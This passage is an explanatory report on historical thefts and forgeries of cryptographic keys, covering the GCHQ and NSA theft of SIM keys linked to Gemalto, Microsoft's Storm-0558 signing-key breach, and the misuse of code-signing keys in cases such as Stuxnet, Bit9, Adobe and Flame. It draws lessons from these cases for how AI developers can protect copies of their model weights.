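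According to The Intercept, GCHQ also read the private messages of Gemalto's employees to find people with access to the key systems, and planted malware on several of the company's computers. "We believe we have their entire network", GCHQ wrote on a slide. It also claimed to have broken into the authentication servers of mobile operators, which hold the other copy of each Ki. Australia's signals agency stole some 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian operator. Together, the agencies targeted SIM keys at the manufacturer, in transit to the operators and at the operators themselves.

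### Gemalto's reply and its critics

Gemalto learned of the operation when The Intercept's reporters asked it for comment, and at first its security team found no trace of a break-in. Six days after the article, Gemalto (2015) reported that its investigation had found that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened". It linked the operation to two attacks it had detected in 2010 without knowing who was behind them. In June somebody had tried to spy on the office network at a French site, and in July somebody had sent a customer infected e-mails that appeared to come from Gemalto.

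Gemalto denied that the agencies could have stolen keys from it on a massive scale. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks, while the keys were on separate networks with no outside connection. It also said that well before 2010 it had introduced a secure system for sending keys to operators, which it used with rare exceptions, and that it had never sold SIM cards to the Somali operator.

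GCHQ's report partly supports this. GCHQ noted that large SIM suppliers were using strong encryption as standard, and it recorded no results for two Pakistani operators that, according to Gemalto, had received their keys through the secure system. But Gemalto claimed more than the report shows. It presented the 38 appearances as 2% of all key exchanges, whereas GCHQ had counted e-mail addresses. Another 298 of those addresses were with general providers such as Gmail, where anyone in the industry might have an account. GCHQ thought the lack of Pakistani results might be due to either better encryption or poor targeting. It also already had a store of keys from both operators, so the secure system, if it was the obstacle, had blocked only one way of getting them.

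The claim about the office networks is harder to judge. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015), Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union said that Gemalto seemed to have asked its security team what attacks they had noticed, a question that would not reveal the successful ones. Ronald Prins, whose firm had investigated DigiNotar, said nobody could do a true forensic investigation of such a complex environment in that time. Prins also told Motherboard that Gemalto could not know whether the traces it had found were the NSA's. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, conceded in the same article that the agencies might have breached only the office network.

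GCHQ's boast about "their entire network" doesn't settle the question either, because it states a belief and lists no keys. The counts in the harvesting report come from intercepted messages, not from Gemalto's production machines. The documents establish that the agencies stole keys in bulk from the industry and had a foothold in Gemalto, but not how many keys, if any, came from Gemalto's own stores. Gemalto's assurance that those stores had no outside connection deserves some caution, because RSA's executives described their manufacturing network in much the same way. Gemalto also had to get its keys from the factory to hundreds of operators.

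Gemalto also maintained that stolen keys would expose only calls on 2G, the second generation of mobile networks, which most operators in the targeted countries were still using. Many of the cards were prepaid and lasted only three to six months. It argued that a thief with a key from a newer 3G or 4G card could not connect to the network and so could not spy on anyone. Green called this flatly wrong, because no encryption withstands the theft of its keys. A passive listener does not need to connect to the network, and a card's short life does not protect calls that somebody has already recorded.

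The company's better argument was that some operators use a secret formula to combine Ki with the random number, and a thief would need that formula too. Green doubted that this would stop GCHQ and the NSA, which could analyse a card and work the formula out. GCHQ's report lists 3G keys among the next things to collect, so the agency evidently thought they had some use. Deutsche Telekom took the danger seriously enough to change the encryption algorithms on its Gemalto cards.

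### Counting the copies of a model's weights

The weights of a commercial model have to be kept in many places at once, as seeds and SIM keys do. A developer needs them on every group of servers that answers customers' prompts, and those servers often belong to someone else. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as directly. There are also backups, versions saved during training, compressed versions that are cheaper to run, and perhaps copies for a partner or an outside tester. A security team that knows only about the master copy can't protect the others, just as locking up RSA's fobs would not have protected the seeds in its warehouse.

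Extra copies are more dangerous for weights than for seeds. The CD that RSA sent a customer held only that customer's seeds, so a thief who stole it could not imitate anyone else's fobs. Every working copy of a model's weights is the whole model, so a cloud company that hosts it for a few customers in one country holds as much as the developer does. A thief can choose the host with the weakest defences. RAND advises developers to keep all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems, which helps, but each new region or partner adds more systems.

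Some copies exist only for convenience. RSA did not need the seeds of fobs it had already delivered, except to help customers who lost their copies. If RSA had deleted those seeds or moved them to disks in a vault, the intruders would have found only the seeds of fobs not yet delivered. A developer can do the same with retired models and versions left over from training. As Bellovin pointed out, keeping fewer backups raises the risk of losing something that was very expensive to make. An encrypted offline backup is a reasonable compromise for weights that nobody is using.

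Transfers need the same attention as copies. GCHQ was most successful where one company passed keys to another, and most of the addresses it found belonged to companies further along the chain than the SIM makers. A developer can encrypt its weights before sending them to a cloud host, but the host's machines have to decrypt them to run the model. The weights' security then depends on whether the host's engineers copy the file to a test server or forward it to a contractor. It helps to agree before the first transfer on which machines may hold the weights and how this will be checked.

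Links into isolated stores are easy to overlook because they exist for good reasons. RSA's firewall rule let the business side fill orders, and a rule about which machines can connect could not have been narrower. A limit on quantity would have helped more. If the warehouse had released at most one normal batch every 15 minutes, the intruders would have left with 36 batches after nine hours, or would have had to stay much longer while RSA was hunting them.

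Such a limit is harder to set for weights. A company that ships fobs can estimate how many seeds it needs in an hour, but a new server needs the entire model before it can answer its first prompt, so a legitimate transfer is as large as a theft. The developer has to restrict transfers by destination, allowing large ones only to machines it has approved. It can keep all other links slow, so that copying such a large file over them takes a long time. Without that restriction, a connection of ten gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, can move a terabyte in under a quarter of an hour.

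## Scope and lifetime of a key: the Storm-0558 theft from Microsoft

The group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China needed only one stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' e-mail in 2023. The intruders at RSA had to copy SecurID seeds in bulk, because each seed could be used to imitate only one fob.

The damage from a stolen key depends on its scope (what it opens) and its lifetime (how long relying parties accept it). A key that covers one customer's logins for a month is worth far less to a thief than one that covers everybody's logins for years. The owner chooses both limits, but they have no effect unless relying parties enforce them. Microsoft had intended its key only for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021, but Storm-0558 was able to use it to open government mailboxes in May 2023.

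### How a mail server checks an access token

The access token that a diplomat receives at login identifies the user, the system that issued it, the application it is for and the key that signed it. The mail server looks up the matching public key in a published list and uses it to check the signature, without contacting the identity system. It should also check that the token is meant for e-mail and that the issuer has authority over this user.

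Checking a token's signature is quick because the service doesn't have to contact a central system for every request. But a thief who has the signing key can make tokens on any computer. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how a thief could write the victim's e-mail address into a token, sign it and submit it. The identity system would have no record of the token because it didn't issue it.

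Wiz considers the signing keys of login systems "probably the most powerful secrets in the modern world". Someone who steals a key that signs access tokens can use it to open mailboxes directly. Someone who stole the key of Google's website would still have to lure people to an impostor's server, as the attacker did with DigiNotar's rogue certificate.

### A consumer key from 2016 in the enterprise mail system

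Microsoft runs separate identity systems for consumers and for organisations, each with its own signing keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had automated key rotation in the enterprise system, but staff rotated the consumer keys by hand and infrequently. In 2021, after manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys. Nothing alerted the responsible teams that a key was getting old. Microsoft had also put off retiring the 2016 key because it had trouble strengthening the consumer key system.

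Wiz identified the stolen key from archived copies of Microsoft's public list of keys. One key, listed since at least 2016, disappeared between 27 June and 5 July 2023, and its fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. Its certificate had expired on 4 April 2021, but the key was still on the list and the mail system still accepted it. Schneier (2023), in *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese*, inferred that the validity check for keys must be faulty.

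The limit on the key's scope failed because of a misunderstanding between programmers. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the failure to September 2018, when the company began publishing consumer and enterprise keys in a common list for applications that serve both kinds of user. These applications must check that a key belongs to the right system. Microsoft's documentation explained this, but the code library it gave programmers checked only the signature. When the mail system switched to the common list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library made both checks. The mail system therefore accepted a token for a State Department mailbox that was signed with a consumer key.

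The key's scope thus grew six years after Microsoft made it, without any change to the key itself. If the group stole the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, it had the key for months before it could use it to open enterprise mail. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered this wider access, and thinks the group may have found it by trial and error.

Wiz concluded that the group could also have used the key to forge logins to SharePoint, Teams, OneDrive and outside applications that offer a "login with Microsoft" button. Microsoft is confident that the group used it only for e-mail. Most owners of outside applications cannot check this, because few record which key signed a login.

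### What the group took, and how the State Department noticed

The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone, none of them classified, according to AFP's *US State Department says 60,000 emails taken in alleged Chinese hack* (2023).

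The group's choices limited these numbers more than the key did. According to the Board, the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations. Microsoft believes the group kept its list of targets short to reduce the risk of detection.

The State Department detected the intrusion anyway. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of every time an application opened an e-mail. Its analysts had listed the applications that normally did so and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag anything unusual. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft on Friday, 16 June.

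Microsoft first assumed that malware on the victims' devices was stealing genuine access tokens, and on its advice Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting devices. But the sessions on the mail server did not match any tokens in the identity system's logs, and on 26 June Microsoft realised that somebody was forging tokens with a consumer key.

The group's use of a consumer key to sign enterprise tokens helped the investigators. No Microsoft system does this, so every such token was a forgery, and Microsoft could search its logs for them. If the group had used a current enterprise key, its tokens would have been much harder to tell from real ones.

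Most victims could not investigate the intrusion as the State Department had. The Commerce Department had not bought the premium licence, and when Microsoft turned on the log for it, the log recorded only later activity. Microsoft initially dated the Commerce intrusion to 21 June, but other records later showed access on 6 June. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, re-enacted the downloads and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the premium log, but Microsoft had not collected those entries for customers without the licence. The Board recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for security logs, a practice Microsoft had only recently ended.

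The sources give different dates for when the key stopped working. The Board gives 24 June, two days before it says Microsoft discovered the forgery. Microsoft's account (2023) is easier to follow. The company blocked the key for enterprise mail on 27 June, finished replacing it on 29 June and blocked the remaining consumer uses on 3 July. The group soon turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes.

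### A theft without an explanation

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key. One was that an insider had copied it when it was made, and another was that the group had used a quantum computer to derive it from the matching public key. Separate teams tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen, and that Microsoft would notice if it did.

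In September 2023 Microsoft announced that it had finished its technical investigation. According to its account, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of the crashed program's memory, called a crash dump. The dump included the key because of a software error. Staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging area on the corporate network, and scanning tools missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that area. Microsoft called this the "most probable mechanism", but acknowledged that it no longer had logs that could show the group taking the file.

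But Microsoft had not found any crash dump containing the key. It realised soon after publication that the account was wrong and told the Board so in November, but corrected the public version only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. The correction also withdrew part of the explanation, since the software error affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether it contained the key. Uren (2024), in *CSRB Lashes Microsoft’s ‘Cascade of Security Failures’ + Supply Chain Compromises*, downgraded the theory from "most probable" to "theoretically possible". SecurityWeek still presented the original version as fact in its coverage of Microsoft's April 2025 progress report.

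The evidence for the 2021 intrusion is stronger than the evidence for the crash dump. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave one of its engineers a corporate login. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's computer. The group captured an access token, used it to enter the corporate network and looked for documents about Microsoft's login systems. This is the only other intrusion by the group that Microsoft knows of, which makes a connection plausible, but nothing directly links it to the key. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that the key left the signing environment by mistake and that the group found it through the engineer's account.

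The Board called the loss of a key by unknown means "far more significant" than an ordinary loss, because the owner cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness that exposed the key, and a replacement may leak in the same way. The owner also doesn't know when the theft happened, so it can't tell how far back to look for forgeries or which other secrets the thief could have reached. RSA at least knew which server its seeds were taken from, over what connection and on which day.

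Microsoft responded by revoking every consumer key that had been valid at the time and issuing new ones from a better isolated system. This was sensible because it did not depend on any one theory of the theft being right. Microsoft also saw the group try and fail to make tokens with the revoked key, which suggests that the group had no other key. The Board nevertheless considered the possible theft of other keys unresolved, and a group with a second key might well have saved it for later.

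### The Board's remedies

The Board asked the large American cloud companies how they protected their login systems, and based its recommendations on practices that at least one of them already used. Several had rebuilt these systems after Operation Aurora, a 2009 Chinese hacking campaign against Google and other companies. Google has since linked the group behind Aurora to the one behind the Microsoft theft.

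One recommendation is to rotate keys automatically and often, for example every month, and to monitor the system that does it. If the group did take the key in 2021, monthly rotation would have made it useless before the flaw appeared in the mail system in 2022. A thief with lasting access could still steal each new key, but would risk discovery each time.

The Board also wanted each key to have a narrower scope, ideally a single customer. Attackers would then have needed 22 keys to get the mail of 22 organisations. Oracle gives each customer a separate key pair. Amazon derives narrow keys for signing individual requests, so a captured signature can authorise only the same action again. To make such limits effective, the Board recommended that all of a company's services use the same code to check tokens, instead of leaving each team to add the missing steps.

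A database of issued tokens would catch forgeries even if the thief had a current key. Google gives each token a unique number where it can and records it at issue, so a forged token has no matching entry. But the relying party must then look up each token, which signatures were meant to make unnecessary. The Board acknowledged that the method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins, which are the applications that worried Wiz. A simpler alternative is to put an undocumented detail into genuine tokens and raise an alarm when it is missing. A careful forger may copy the detail, so the Board saw this as a way to detect forgeries rather than prevent them.

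The Board recommended storing keys in isolated systems and, where feasible, in dedicated HSMs. Schneier had written that the stolen key was supposed to stay in an HSM. But for Microsoft's crash-dump theory to be true, the key must have been in the memory of an ordinary program, where a properly used HSM would never have put it. The Board accepted that traditional HSMs may not be viable "in some situations and levels of scale", but still supported the principle of keeping keys apart and releasing as little as possible. Cloud companies sign huge numbers of tokens, and using a separate device for every signature adds delay. Microsoft has designed an HSM chip that goes inside its servers to avoid this delay, and has published the chip's firmware.

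Finally, the Board recommended logging all access to keys and keeping the logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years after it expires. It suggested keeping some especially valuable logs for ten years or more. The two-year period has to run from the day relying parties stop accepting the key, because two years from the expiry date in the stolen key's certificate would have ended in April 2023, ten weeks before the State Department's call.

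### What Microsoft had changed by July 2026

In November 2023, four months before the Board reported, Microsoft promised to move its signing keys into HSMs and rotate them with "no potential for human access, whatsoever", according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) says that both the consumer and enterprise systems generate, store and automatically rotate these keys in HSMs. By April 2025 Microsoft had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential computing, which shields a running program from the machine's administrators. Microsoft said these changes address the routes it "suspect[s]" the group used, so it evidently still had no proof that the group used them.

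By its November 2025 report, Microsoft had moved about 95% of the machines that sign enterprise tokens to confidential computing. Its standard code checked more than 94% of the enterprise system's tokens within Microsoft, up from 90% in April. Microsoft said only that its checks against records of issued tokens had "high coverage for critical tokens". It also said it had divided up the scope of many types of key. It now keeps security logs from its production systems in a central store for two years. This meets the Board's minimum only if the store also keeps the logs from a key's working life, which was seven years for the 2016 key.

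The figures for 2026 are less specific. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the security programme's objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. *Securing our future* (2026) gives a figure of 98.7% for the isolation of credentials between separate parts of Microsoft's systems. Neither announcement gives a figure for signing keys.

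All these numbers come from Microsoft, and high percentages are less reassuring here than elsewhere because a single forgotten key and a single missing check were enough for the 2023 breach. The move to HSMs and automatic rotation is the more important change, because it removes the conditions that let a key from 2016 still work in 2023.

### Which remedies carry over to model weights

A stolen signing key is useful only while relying parties accept what it signs, and several of the Board's remedies work by changing what those parties accept. Stolen weights can be used without anyone's acceptance, so those remedies have no equivalent once a copy has been stolen.

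Unlike rotating a key, releasing a new model every few months does not disable stolen copies of the old one. Expiry dates on the developer's own copies still help protect against future theft. An automatic rule that deletes a test copy after 30 days, or alerts someone if it is still there, would prevent the kind of neglect that kept the 2016 key in service.

As a partial counterpart to a database of issued tokens, a developer can compare the answers its model produces with the requests its customers have made, and investigate any answers without a matching request. This could expose an intruder who is using the model on the developer's own servers, provided the intruder cannot alter both sets of records, but it would not detect a copy running elsewhere.

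Limiting how much a theft exposes is difficult because every working copy contains the whole model. A developer can encrypt the copies with a different key for each data centre, so that a thief who steals one centre's key cannot read an encrypted copy taken from another. However, separate keys do not protect a copy once a server has decrypted it. The other option is to send a less capable model to sites with weaker security, which limits what the developer can sell there.

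Isolated storage suits backups of the weights. For a model in use, the difficulty the Board recognised with HSMs is much greater, because the protected hardware would have to run the entire model, not just produce a short signature.

The lesson about log retention applies to weights almost unchanged, except that logs for weights need to be kept longer than logs for keys. Suppose a developer finds signs in 2029 that a foreign laboratory has been running a model the developer trained in 2026. To learn how the copy got out, the developer will need records from 2026 of every person and machine that read or moved the files. Keeping logs for two years after the model is retired may be too short, since a stolen copy still works after the original is withdrawn. The logs are small compared with the weights, so deleting them early saves little storage.

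## Stolen and forged code-signing keys

Storm-0558 used its stolen key to forge logins. Software publishers sign their programs with private keys, and an attacker who can produce a publisher's signature can get malware onto computers that would otherwise block it or warn the user. Thousands of companies hold such keys, so researchers have been able to count cases of misuse as well as investigate the famous ones.

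### What a signature on a program proves

A publisher signs a program the same way as any other message and attaches a certificate from a certificate authority (CA). If Windows finds the signature and certificate valid, nobody has changed the file since the key holder signed it, and the CA believed the key holder was the company named in the certificate.

A code signature does not show that a program is safe, as *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) points out, but security software treats signed programs more favorably. Microsoft's SmartScreen filter scores downloads by reputation. Until 2024, it gave a good score from the start to publishers with an extended validation (EV) certificate, which a certificate authority issues only after stricter checks on the applicant. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras) reports that antivirus programs often don't scan signed files.

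Even when a signature correctly identifies a program's publisher, the program may also load files that the publisher has never seen. The Hacker News' *ValleyRAT Backdoor Hides in Signed Adware That Users Add to Antivirus Exclusions* (2026) describes attackers who used a signed wallpaper program to load a backdoor, which ran inside the trusted program and disabled Windows' antivirus.

Windows will also accept a program's signature after the certificate has expired if the publisher had an independent service sign the date and time. This keeps both old software and old malware working. Kim and colleagues estimated that 80% of abused certificates remain a threat for more than 5.6 years after they are first used to sign malware.

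An attacker can get a valid signature in someone else's name by stealing the key, sending files to the publisher's signing system, tricking a certificate authority into issuing a certificate, or breaking the cryptography behind the signature.

### Stolen keys: Stuxnet and Bit9

Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010, reprogrammed industrial control equipment and hid the changes from the operators (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*). Its best-known target was Iran's uranium enrichment programme. The worm included a driver, a component that runs deep inside Windows. According to a timeline in University of Texas lecture slides, the driver was unsigned in June 2009, but by 25 January 2010 the attackers had signed one with the key of Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. The certificate authority revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July, a month after an antivirus company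 in Belarus reported the worm. The next day a new driver turned up, signed with the key of JMicron, another Taiwanese chip company.

Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got the keys. Securelist's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates* suggests that both companies' computers were infected with a trojan such as Zeus, which collects certificates and keys, and that the attackers then used or bought what it had collected. *Another Signed Stuxnet Binary* repeats an observation that both companies have offices in Hsinchu. The shared location would also fit theft by an insider or a burglar, but it may just reflect how many Taiwanese chip companies are based there.

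The theft from Bit9, an American security company, is better documented. Bit9 sold software that blocked every program not on a customer's approved list. Bit9 was on the list by default, so a protected computer would run anything with Bit9's signature (KrebsOnSecurity, 2013).

In July 2012 intruders broke into a Bit9 web server by SQL injection, a common attack that slips database commands into a website's input. An employee had recently started a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that contained an old signing key. Bit9 had not used the key since January, but the key's certificate was valid until May 2013. The intruders signed 33 files and used the malware against three of Bit9's customers, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013). Bit9's chief technology officer said the campaign used the company but was not directed at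 it.

Bit9 learned of the break-in from an outsider on 29 January 2013. According to Dark Reading's *Bit9's Delicate Disclosure Dance A Sign Of The Times*, the company had noticed nothing because the virtual machine had been switched off from late July until the new year. Bit9 also admitted that it had failed to install its own product on a handful of its computers.

### A misused signing system: Adobe

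Adobe kept its signing keys in HSMs, but intruders still got their own files signed. They took over one Adobe computer and moved from there to a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished programs. The build server had permission to request signatures. Adobe's security chief, Brad Arkin, said in a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Adobe Signing Certificate Hijacked, Company Will Revoke* (2012) that the intruders sent their files to the signing service by the same protocol Adobe used for genuine software.

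Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) lists three malicious files with signatures from 25 and 26 July 2012. Two made up a tool that extracts hashed passwords from Windows, and the third was apparently a malicious add-on for web servers. *Adobe Code Signing Certificate used to sign malware, who to blame?* (Paganini, 2012) quotes Adobe's assurance that the key never left the hardware security module (HSM). As at DigiNotar, the HSM protected the key but could not distinguish legitimate requests from illegitimate ones.

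The build server did not meet Adobe's standards for such machines, and Arkin said the company was investigating why the server had been allowed to request signatures, according to Computerwoche's *Hackers compromise Adobe server, use it to digitally sign malicious files*. On 4 October, ten weeks after the malicious signatures, Adobe revoked the certificate for everything signed after 10 July. Programs signed earlier kept working, but Adobe had to re-sign newer ones with another key and send out updates.

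### Certificates obtained by deceit

An attacker can also apply to a certificate authority for a certificate, either through a shell company or in the name of a real business. The attacker holds the signing key from the start and doesn't have to break into anything.

Kozák and colleagues searched 28 internet forums and dozens of illicit sites in 2017 and found four leading sellers of code-signing certificates. An ordinary certificate cost a few hundred dollars and an extended-validation (EV) certificate a few thousand. One seller's online shop added a certificate about every two days and took in $16,150 over 104 days, roughly $310 per certificate. The sellers' advertisements and buyers' requests suggest that much of the demand came from malware authors who wanted to get past Microsoft's SmartScreen filter.

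The team also collected 14,221 recent samples of signed malware. Among those with a trustworthy date, about 45% of the certificates were used to sign malware within a month of issue. Thieves would find it hard to obtain so many new certificates by stealing keys, but a shop that keeps applying for them could do so easily. This evidence is indirect because sellers don't publish their certificates' serial numbers. The team found only five certificates in its samples that were likely matches to the shop.

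The method still works. Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026), in which Anthropic's model Claude analyzes a malware sample, describes a fake advertising contract that is a renamed copy of Microsoft Word. When the victim opens it, Word loads a malicious file from the same folder. That file is signed with a new EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. A chiropractor has little reason to sign software, so someone else probably applied for the certificate in the practice's name. The attackers have used the same servers with similar lures since late 2025.

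Attackers can also target the certificate authority (CA) itself, as DigiNotar's intruder did. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* that hackers had entered a system at DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, through a screenshot in a support request. According to the headline, they stole 75 signatures, which benefited a trojan dating from 2008.

### A forged certificate: Flame

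A certificate authority (CA) signs only a hash of a certificate, so its signature is also valid on any other certificate with the same hash. Two inputs with the same hash are called a collision. Researchers found collisions for MD5, an old hash function, in 2004, and in 2008 a team used a more powerful collision attack to forge a working CA certificate.

Flame, an espionage program discovered in 2012 mainly on computers in Iran, spread through local networks by posing as a Windows update. Its makers had exploited a Microsoft service that issued certificates for software licences. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) explains that customers could obtain these certificates without access to Microsoft's internal systems, and that the chain of signatures behind them led to a Microsoft root key. Versions of Windows before Vista accepted the certificates for signing programs.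 Vista and later versions did not, because the certificates contained a licensing field marked "critical" that those versions did not recognise, and the rules require software to reject a certificate with a critical field it doesn't understand.

The attackers therefore needed a certificate without that field. The service still used MD5, and it assigned serial numbers and dates predictably, so the attackers could request several certificates and work out almost exactly what the next one would contain. They then computed two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was an ordinary licence certificate, and the other hid the critical field inside an obsolete field that Windows did not use. Microsoft's service signed the harmless certificate, and the attackers copied the signature onto the other one. They could now sign programs that every version of Windows accepted as Microsoft's, without having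 stolen Microsoft's key.

In *Counter-cryptanalysis*, Stevens checked the forged certificate with a program that looks for traces of a collision attack. The program found them in 0.03 seconds, without needing the harmless certificate that shared the forgery's MD5 hash. The attackers had used a variant of the attack unknown to academic researchers. Stevens estimates that it took more than 2^44.3 (about 22 trillion) MD5 computations, which is similar to the published attack. Stevens guesses that the attackers began work before a free toolkit for such attacks came out in 2009.

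Microsoft had been replacing MD5 since at least 2008 but had overlooked the licensing service. After the discovery, it invalidated all the service's past and present certificate authorities. It gave the new authorities a separate root that Windows does not trust and stopped them from issuing code-signing certificates.

### How common each method is

Kim and colleagues made the first systematic study of signed malware in 2017, starting from reports on more than a million signed malicious files. They closely examined 325 samples, of which 189 had valid signatures, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*. The rest had signatures that did not match the file, often copied from another program. Even a copied signature could fool 34 antivirus products.

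The team judged that 72 certificates had probably been compromised at the publisher and that 27 had been issued to impostors. Eight publishers confirmed the misuse, and five of them had not known about it. The study also traced a family of malware that infects programmers' computers and inserts itself into programs before they are signed, so the publishers signed the malware with their own keys. From 180 infected programmers' computers, it could reach 93,016 others.

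The largest study so far is *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 3.2 million signed malicious files, including adware, and found 43,286 abused certificates, of which recognised CAs had issued 23,252. They attributed 284 to a stolen key or a hijacked signing machine, 193 to the theft of a real company's identity and 125 to an invented company.

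By these figures, deceit is now slightly more common than theft, which fits the shift Kozák and colleagues saw. But the team could not classify the other 22,650 certificates, or 97%, because its labels depend on the reasons CAs give for revoking certificates. Most CAs revoke few certificates and give reasons for even fewer. CAs had revoked only 17.6% of the certificates used for outright malware, and they can no longer revoke some of the others.

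In the study, malware signed with a stolen key circulated for an average of 66 days before it first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. The average was 25 days when the certificate had been issued under a stolen identity and 39 days when the identity was invented. After a theft, owners kept signing legitimate software with 78% of the certificates, so most apparently didn't know their keys had been stolen.

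Zhao and colleagues also show that small changes to a name can be enough to deceive a CA twice. Some applicants changed "LLC" to its Russian equivalent, or replaced a capital I with a small l. Others inserted an invisible character, so that two different names looked identical. In one case Sectigo, a large CA, revoked two certificates that an attacker had used to sign malware, then issued the same attacker 16 more.

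### The hardware rule of 2023

For years, a publisher with an ordinary certificate could create its signing key in software and keep it as a file on any computer. Only EV certificates required special hardware. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and software makers agree on common rules, extended the hardware requirement to all publishers from 1 June 2023. Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022) explains that a certified device must now generate the key and prevent its export. The publisher can use a USB device or an HSM. Some CAs also rent out space in their own HSMs. DigiCert's *New private key storage requirement for standard code signing certificates* (2022) advertises a cloud service for publishers who don't want to handle a device.

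The rule should prevent a theft like Bit9's, because an intruder on a forgotten virtual machine would find no key to copy. Nobody seems to have measured the rule's effect properly yet. Zhao and colleagues count it among the notable improvements since 2017, but they don't compare thefts before and after it. Their collection ends in October 2024, and the rule applied only to new certificates. CAs sold certificates for up to three years, so some keys in ordinary files could have remained in use until 2026.

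The limits of the hardware requirement are clearer. Adobe's key was already in a hardware security module (HSM). The requirement also doesn't stop a certificate authority (CA) from issuing a certificate to an impostor, who then only has to keep the key in a secure device. Extended validation (EV) certificates already came under the requirement when sellers were offering them in 2017, and the chiropractor's certificate was also an EV certificate.

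### Build systems and the machines that hold weights

Where the route is known, the intruders came in through ordinary machines: a build server at Adobe, a forgotten virtual machine at Bit9, programmers' own computers. None is known to have extracted a key from an HSM, partly because far more keys were kept on ordinary machines than in HSMs, and partly because a theft from an HSM might go unnoticed. Still, publishers have to connect their build systems to their signing keys every working day, and attackers have repeatedly used that connection.

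An attacker could steal an AI developer's model weights through its build server, even if that server contains no weights. The servers that run a model need frequent software updates, and any program with access to a server's memory can read the weights there. An intruder on the build server could add a few lines of code to the next update, which the developer would then sign and install on those servers. The developer therefore has to protect the build server as strictly as the servers that hold the weights, and have a second person check what goes into each update.

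Flame's attack on the signature itself has only a loose counterpart for weights. Windows either accepts a certificate or rejects it, so a forged certificate that passes the check works as well as a genuine one. A model doesn't have to pass such a check to be useful. A rival who wants a model's abilities without its weights has to produce different weights that do the same work, for example by training a new model on the original's answers, and the new model may be better or worse than the original.

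A more direct attack is to break the encryption around the weights, which gives the whole model to anyone who has copied an encrypted backup or recorded a transfer between data centres. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 make this less far-fetched. A developer that drops a weak algorithm must find every backup and connection that still uses it, including any in its own equivalent of Microsoft's licensing service. Re-encrypting a backup with a stronger algorithm does not protect copies that someone has already taken.

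Of the ways attackers have obtained code-signing certificates, deception applies most easily to model weights. A developer that lets other companies host or test its weights may hand them to an impostor. Checking identities is a certificate authority's job, yet in 2017 a few thousand dollars could buy a certificate that had passed the strictest checks.

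## Offline root keys and signing ceremonies

A root key signs only the public keys of a few subordinates, so its owner can keep it on a switched-off device in a safe nearly all the time. The subordinate keys are used for routine signing, which a software publisher needs to do every working day.

Keeping root keys offline also makes it easier to recover from a theft. If someone stole Let's Encrypt's intermediate key YR1, Let's Encrypt could bring Root YR out of storage, sign a replacement and revoke YR1. A theft of the root key X1 would be harder to fix, because browser and operating system makers would all have to remove it from their software, and devices that no longer get updates would keep trusting it.

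The best-documented offline key is the root key of the domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Whoever intercepted Google's users in Iran in 2011 probably planted false DNS entries. An extension called DNSSEC uses signatures to guard against such entries. Signatures at each level of the directory authenticate the keys of the level below, and the root key authenticates the top level. The relying parties are resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users.

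Two organisations share the signing at the top. Verisign, an American company, signs the entries with a working key that it replaces every quarter. IANA, run by an affiliate of the internet's naming body ICANN, holds the root key and uses it only to sign the list of valid keys, including Verisign's. IANA keeps the root key in an HSM with no network connection. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* points out the drawback that people have to gather around the device from time to time to make new signatures. IANA does this four times a year, in a scripted event called a key ceremony.

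### An afternoon in El Segundo

IANA keeps the key at two sites, in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, and in Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) took place in Culpeper in April. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) took place in El Segundo on 12 August, with the following day in reserve.

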